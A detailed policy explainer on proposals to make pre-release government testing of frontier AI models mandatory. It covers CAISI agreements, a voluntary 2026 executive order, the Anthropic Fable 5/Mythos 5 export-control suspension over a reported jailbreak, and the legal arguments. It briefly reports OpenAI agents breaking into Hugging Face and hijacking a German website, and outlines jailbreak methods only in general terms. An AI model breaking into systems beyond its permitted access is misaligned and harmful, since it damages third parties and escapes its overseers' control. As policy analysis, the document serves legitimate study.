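# Binding Law on Pre-Release Access to Frontier AI Models and Their Safeguards, and Its Equal Enforcement

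## What pre-release access and safeguards are, and what is voluntary today

Pre-release access means that the developer of an AI model lets a government body or an outside evaluator test the model before releasing it. Governments want this mostly for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because these could give the most help to someone trying to break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Safeguards are measures the developer uses to try to keep a released model from giving that help. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running automatic filters, and monitoring how customers use the model.

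No federal statute in the United States requires developers to give such access or maintain such safeguards. Developers do both voluntarily, under agreements with a small office in the Commerce Department, an executive order of June 2026, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Some states and the European Union have gone further and impose duties such as incident reporting. It remains unsettled whether Congress should make access and safeguards mandatory, and whether it could then hold competing companies to the same requirements. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and discussion drafts circulating in early December, with no clear consensus on which of their core ideas could reach a final text.

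### From training to release

A model reaches the public in stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three that the company uses. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, which OpenAI calls internal deployment. Finally, outside people and organisations get access. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. An internal advisory group may look at the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

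OpenAI published this description in November 2026, four months after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and it presents the stricter procedure partly as a response. It also says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards. All of this is the company's own account. A model may do real work inside the company before "release" in the ordinary sense, so a law that attaches a duty to release has to specify which step counts as release.

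Outside testers ask narrower questions than the developer does. The US government's testers look chiefly at whether a model could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Among other things, they try to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes an example, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem that the company Scale AI built with the government's testing body. The questions cover topics such as synthesis procedures that could yield either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and reported that they generally got about half of the questions right, with the best at about 67%. Models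 that recognised a question as open to misuse still usually answered it. These results don't measure weapon-making ability, and an answer is not always a failure, because Scale deliberately chose questions with ambiguous uses.

Testing is less mature for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake in an earlier step.

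### Capability and the safeguards around it

A model's capability is what it can do when nothing restrains it. Its safeguards determine how much of that capability a user can reach. DualChem's accuracy figures are about capability, while the finding that models answered questions they had identified as risky is about safeguards.

If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a tester who sees only the released version has trouble telling whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The difference matters a great deal once somebody finds a way around the refusal. Developers therefore frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce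 Department's standards agency. Testing the product with its safeguards on is a separate exercise, and good results in one don't imply good results in the other.

One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. If a user asks for the recipe of a nerve agent and the main model starts to give it, the classifier can cut the answer off before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that a model which normally refuses to write a computer virus writes one. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, such as writing one kind of computer virus, while the model still refuses other dangerous requests. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, so someone who had one for biology could get answers to question after question about pathogens.

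Developers and outside testers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. A company might ask a few chemists to spend two weeks trying to get a poison recipe out of its model, and then fix any weaknesses they find.

Classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer controls the computers the model runs on. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or change it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) names Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as one of the advanced open models. After publication, the developer can't recall the copies or watch what people do with them, so testing before publication matters more for such a model than for one its developer can still switch off.

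### Testing by agreement

According to NIST's announcement, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is industry's main point of contact in the US government for such testing. The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. A 2023 executive order from President Biden had included mandatory information-sharing with the federal government. According to the news site NOTUS, tech groups threatened to challenge that order, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office.

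The testing agreements outlived it. CAISI's predecessor announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the administration's priorities. The agreements provide for evaluating models before and after release, and for joint research. They allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

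By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major US frontier developer now took part, but it did not count Meta. NIST did not say how many evaluations had led a developer to change or delay a release, so the total is stronger evidence that developers cooperated than that the evaluations had an effect.

CAISI is also a fragile basis for a national testing regime. It has no permanent legal standing, since bills to write it into statute have not passed. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, and reported in November that it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In April the administration hired a director and removed him within days. His successor stayed a few months. In the autumn the administration renamed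 it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news website The Information, described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to two White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the findings; others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

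### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In early May, just before CAISI announced the new agreements, reports appeared that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. It was responding to Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose skill at finding security flaws in software had alarmed intelligence officials. The order Trump eventually signed made review voluntary. He had postponed an earlier version in May, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

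Section 3 of the signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It assigns tasks to officials but none to developers. Officials must build a classified benchmarking process to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold after consulting other officials.

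Officials must also design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer could also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early, in part so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though press accounts such as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* commonly treat it as a period before release in general. Those partners may have the model for a while before the public does, and the order does not fix how long. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered four days would be within the terms. Because the benchmark concerns only cyber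 capabilities, the order's wording would not cover a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of pathogens, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to agencies. The order therefore neither creates nor removes any power to block a model. In the same month, the government ordered two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline by a separate route.

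Section 5 also says that the order creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer that thought officials had mishandled its model, or had treated a rival more leniently, would have to base its complaint on some other law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" it builds, with benchmarks at the NSA and a government-managed review window. That description seems fair. A later Congress could attach duties to these arrangements, and a later president could dismantle them as quickly as Trump dismantled Biden's.

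### The framework since August

The order gave officials 60 days. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. The next day officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), and the administration decided not to publish it.

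Outsiders therefore know the contents only through unnamed people who attended. They told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30 days, only certain employees could use the model, which would be stored in high-security environments, and access would be logged in detail. Officials from several agencies would review the models, with no single office in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form instead of early versions.

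Five weeks later, companies still did not know how to engage the government, who would review their models, or exactly which models were covered, according to sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Attendees had not been allowed to photograph the document and were working from memory. The order makes the benchmarking process classified, which may partly explain the vagueness. A precise threshold may exist that these sources had not seen, but a company that hasn't seen it either would still have trouble knowing how to comply.

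Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted Astra, its most powerful model at the time, for review, and called the process "productive". CBS News, which reported this, noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. There is therefore no public information against which to check Altman's assessment.

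A company that declines breaks no law and can release its model the same day, because the order contains no penalty and no bar on release. It gives up its part in choosing trusted partners under the framework, and perhaps some of the government's goodwill. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The value of that goodwill is hard to judge. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, which a federal judge later called "Orwellian". That dispute had nothing to do with pre-release testing, but other developers will have noticed that the government can hurt a company it disagrees with.

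No public report identifies a company that refused a review, though under these rules a refusal could easily stay private. Some companies may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this worry among companies that officials had not briefed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company commits to running internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team is to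 make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether they do. A committee of independent directors receives the reports.

No government body has a role in any of these four layers. The signatories did not promise to give officials access to a model or to wait for anyone's approval before release. The Accord also contains no specific commitment on jailbreaks. The closest it comes is a promise of internal controls, which each company designs for itself. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies carry out the Accord. The Associated Press observed that the large developers can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them.

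According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reads this as no support for doing so immediately. Companies also differ in which voluntary arrangements they have joined. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five companies with agreements in May.

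### Permission to test, a duty to give access, and power to forbid release

People often use "review" for very different legal arrangements. One is permission to test, in which a developer consents to let officials examine its model. The CAISI agreements and the June framework both work this way. Officials see only what the developer agrees to show them, and a developer that never agreed is not required to show them anything.

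A developer with a legal duty to give access must hand over the model, and a regulator or court can punish it for refusing. Federal law contains no such duty. Biden's order came closer to one than anything now in force because it required developers to share information, but a developer can share information about a model without letting anyone test it.

A duty to give access would not by itself delay a model's release beyond the testing period. Suppose a statute gave officials 30 days to test each covered model, and on the twenty-ninth day they found that a model could plan an attack on a power grid. Unless the statute also let someone forbid release, the developer could lawfully release the model when the period ended, and officials could only try to persuade the developer to wait.

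A government can forbid release by requiring developers to get a licence in advance, which section 3(c) disclaims, or by ordering them to withdraw a model already on sale. It can have this power without any right to test models, but it must then rely on what the developer, a competitor or an outside researcher chooses to report.

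## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials relied on export-control law because no AI statute gave them this power. They acted ten days after President Trump signed the order that made pre-release review voluntary.

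### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers and other measures meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 could go on sale only because of its safeguards, so a way around them was bound to worry officials.

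Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low before the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the administration first threatened export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before it imposed them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had revoked a telecom's access without any such threat.

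Then Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5, found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

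Officials called Anthropic on Friday and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10pm. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users in a few hours.

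### What Anthropic and the officials say happened

In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known software flaws. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

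Anthropic's account of 30 June is fuller than its first statement and a little less mild. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, which the first statement didn't mention. Anthropic says it then gave the same tasks to other models, and that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It reported that every model it tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was testing its own product, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also judged that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge "by all accounts".

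David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's much more serious account in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. He presented all this as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

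Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials also claimed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. This contradicts Anthropic, which says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. The Next Web (2026) noted that the government had still not publicly explained its concern as of 24 June.

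The two sides also disagree about the phone calls. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate, a remark Bracy repeats in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Officials said the company had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The Fox Business source denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

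In both accounts, Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was and did not take the model down when first asked. The accounts differ on whether it also refused a fix, and that depends on which fix officials wanted. Press reports cited by Herrera and Nolan say officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Anthropic could have refused that demand and still been willing to repair the particular flaw, which would help reconcile the two accounts. Most of the witnesses are unnamed, and all have an interest in the outcome. A written notice naming the flaw and the required repair would have left much less in dispute.

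Anthropic and the administration also disagree about the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. An administration official said the company knew a jailbreak could happen and went ahead anyway. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard would stop every jailbreak.

The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers made little difference to it. Suspicion about who had access to Mythos 5 would better explain its inclusion. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak.

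### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Sunday about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the shutdown had taken tools away from defenders. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on Tuesday 16 June. By then the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about the evidence, the legal authority and the conditions for lifting the order.

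The government first eased the order on 26 June. In a new letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and removed the licence requirement for entities on an attached list. The list named more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of those entities and of Anthropic could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed barred. Mythos 5 was the less protected model but came back first, presumably because the government could limit access to named customers.

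The department lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The June executive order had disclaimed mandatory preclearance, but Anthropic had in practice needed an official's approval for this one model, after its release and under a different law.

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Anthropic wrote in its post that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought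 well even of the safeguards in place on 12 June.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made four commitments on 30 June. It will give designated government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. When someone finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, the company will investigate quickly, notify officials and let them test the fix. It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

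It also announced a draft scheme for scoring jailbreak severity, a round-the-clock team to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a programme for outside researchers to submit findings. In the same post, it called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to frontier developers.

The access commitment doesn't specify a number of days, define a material advance, or promise to hold a model back if the government's testers object. A statute would need to be more precise. The commitment still has some force, because Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. According to DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments.

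Other developers received a similar message. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. In July, he told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order, S&P Global (2026) reported. That warning puts pressure on companies to follow a framework that is officially voluntary. In September, Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked," Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported.

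### The legal theory, step by step

Export-control law governs what US companies may send abroad. Congress set out the current powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS applies them through the Export Administration Regulations. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, analyzes the letter and finds its legal backing "novel and uncertain".

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China. They usually concern dealings with specific counterparties, but the letter to Anthropic concerned every foreign national in the world.

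The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 as its regulatory basis. This rule lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A hospital in France is not such a user. The government could answer that anyone with an account might pass access on, and Lutnick relied on the risk of diversion. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

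The letter also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the same section requires. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary for an "is informed" letter.

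The hardest step is showing that anyone exported anything. The regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, the code counts as exported to India. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code.

Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture or code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and the agency has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to count an answer as a release of the model. If an answer is not a release, Commerce had no authority to bar foreign users inside the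 United States. Much the same problem applies to users abroad, who also receive answers and no copy of the model. The argument does not cover foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because access to weights probably is a release.

Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers, and argue that enough answers amount to a transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds by comparing the answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, which is produced from the source code programmers write. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The comparison is good, but it is only an analogy, and a court might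 decide that distilling a frontier model is easier than reverse-engineering a program, or matters more.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different argument: a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. An answer clearly reaches the user, so this argument would avoid the problem of release. However, the letter required a licence for the two models, not for particular answers. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which gives Anthropic another possible defence.

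Legal experts disagree about how much this matters. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the authority "plausible" and the facts murky. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", in part because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The government's position looks fairly strong for the weights but weak for ordinary use of the model, which is what the order stopped.

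### The best case for the government

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export lawyers are used to acting before they have all the facts. If officials concluded that a jailbreak could give foreigners access to cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

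Another argument for the order is that wrongly suspending a model is easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available. Customers lose a suspended model for some weeks. But if a foreign intelligence service used an available one to find a way into a bank's payment system, withdrawing the model afterwards wouldn't fix the vulnerability. Officials also didn't have to rely on their own estimate of the danger, because Anthropic had spent months saying how dangerous an unrestrained Mythos would be. And they asked the company to act before ordering it to.

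The argument depends on the jailbreak having given attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, suspending Fable 5 deprived defenders of a good deal without hindering attackers. The government may have had classified evidence that attackers had no such alternative, and Kessler told the House that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. In S&P Global's account, he did not say whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before the letter went out. Urgency is also a much better defence of acting that first evening than of keeping the suspension in place for the next two and a half weeks.

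### Legion Legaltech v. United States

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the litigation-technology startup Legion, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, and that the model and its answers were informational materials that sanctions law protects from such controls. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that Legion also asked the court to restore its access during the case to prevent the destruction of its business.

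MLex calls Legion a US company and Mealey's calls it Canadian. The difference could matter, since the order barred foreign entities directly, whereas US companies lost the model because of how Anthropic chose to comply. If Legion is a US company, the government could argue that it did not cause Legion's loss.

There is no public report of a ruling. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company what it wanted and may have left the court with nothing to decide. Legion could argue that there is still something to decide because Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. Nobody knows whether a court would accept that answering a prompt is an export, and the department can use the same theory again.

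### No standard, hearing, reasons or deadline

When Anthropic released Fable 5, no published rule defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would stop a model. The executive order's classified benchmark was not due for weeks and was not meant to measure safeguards. Just Security suggested that Commerce could at least publish guidance on the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment. In their letter to Lutnick, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the House members asked similar questions, including whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

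Anthropic had some angry phone calls on a Friday afternoon instead of a hearing. Nobody independent of the dispute reviewed Amazon's evidence before the order took effect, and Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by then. Customers had no part in the process, and Legion learned that it had lost its main tool when the tool stopped working.

The letter gave a general reason, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but not the facts behind it. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick "gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary". Without written findings, Anthropic couldn't show that the government had its facts wrong, and a court would have had little to review.

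The requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted news report. The department had no deadline by which it had to justify the order again or let it lapse. To get its models back, Anthropic had to satisfy the same officials who had taken them down, and the letter of 26 June still allowed Lutnick to change the list of approved users "at any time".

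## Deciding whether the rules should be law: the case for and against

Congress could leave pre-release testing and safeguards to voluntary agreements or require them by statute. It could also choose a lighter measure, such as making developers pay for the harm their models cause or publish how they manage risks. By early December 2026, it had enacted none of these measures.

In their June order against Anthropic, officials stopped two models without any AI statute, so rejecting a statute doesn't guarantee that the government will leave developers alone. An argument for a law requiring access also may not justify a law that lets the government forbid release, because a developer can lose its product to a mistaken ban but loses only some time to a mistaken test.

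### Arguments for a statute

A developer that agrees to testing can later withdraw. It has most reason to do so when testing would hurt it most, such as when a rival is about to release a competing model or when it expects an embarrassing result. Those may also be the times when outsiders most need to see the model. Twenty organisations made a version of this argument to Senate leaders on 16 September, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which said that the laboratories' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects more generally to a safety regime that "depends on which CEO is in charge".

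The testing agreements have held up better than one would expect from this argument. They survived a change of president, and no major developer is publicly known to have left one. Companies have been less reliable about reporting bad news. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board, and company officials kept this quiet for weeks after learning of it. Failing to disclose an incident is different from refusing a test, but voluntary testing also depends on a company's willingness to let outsiders see its problems.

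Another argument for a law is that if every competitor had to do the same testing, a careful company would not fall behind by doing it. Testing and safeguards take time and computing power, and they can irritate customers. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for instance, blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Customers notice a refusal at once but can't easily tell whether a model is safer, so a company that does less may sell sooner and annoy fewer people. Hatheway complains that the companies "racing to ship products and satisfy investors" also decide whether their systems are safe.

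Careful companies may not lose much. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it widely, and that safeguards help to build that trust. He wrote this in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which calls for mandatory rules. Hatheway cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, but wary people won't necessarily pay more for a safer model. A more serious limit on the argument is that a US statute puts only the companies it reaches on an equal footing. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights from abroad might ignore it, which is partly why Lehane also wants compatible international standards.

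The June order supports a different argument, that officials alarmed about a model will use an unsuitable law if they have no suitable one. A law written for another purpose may lack a sensible standard, a hearing or a deadline. On 10 June, two days before the order, Anthropic published a framework urging Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, Quartz (2026) reported.

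A new statute would not prevent this by itself. Congress could create a procedure with written findings and a right of appeal, and the Commerce Department could still send an "is informed" letter because it would be quicker. Drafters who accept the argument therefore have to say whether the new procedure replaces the export-control route for released models or adds a second option.

Companies and their customers also need to know the rules in advance. A hospital that builds its billing software on a model wants to know what could make the model unavailable, and a developer can't design safeguards to meet a threshold it hasn't seen. Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators pressed the White House for details of its review framework in August, according to Fortune. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right later asked the administration to publish the terms. Their letter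 called this "a fundamental responsibility", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The administration could meet much of this demand now by publishing the framework, without Congress. Some details might have to stay secret under either a published framework or a statute, since a full list of the government's cyber tests could help a developer train its model to pass them. A statute can also be vague, but it adds some permanence because an official can't quickly rewrite it, and a court can hold the official to its wording.

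### Arguments against a statute

Anthropic itself used to argue that rules go out of date. In July 2025 it opposed rigid government standards because "evaluation methods become outdated within months", as Axios (2025) reported. A law that required a particular test might oblige developers to keep running it after their models had learned to pass it easily, while nobody tested for newer dangers. Congress is slow to amend laws, so the outdated requirement could last for years.

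The usual reply is to put the duty in the statute and leave the tests to an agency. Lehane presumably means something like this when he asks for regulation "that can evolve as the technology does". It is a good reply, but an agency that can change the tests quickly can also surprise companies, which removes some of the predictability the statute was supposed to provide. Requiring the agency to consult and give notice before changing a test would restore part of it.

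In September, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, said Congress should learn more about the technology before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Senator John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican whose bill Paul was blocking, replied that another study could mean more delay. Paul's example shows why a broad definition is dangerous, but a bill limited to a handful of frontier developers would avoid most of the problem.

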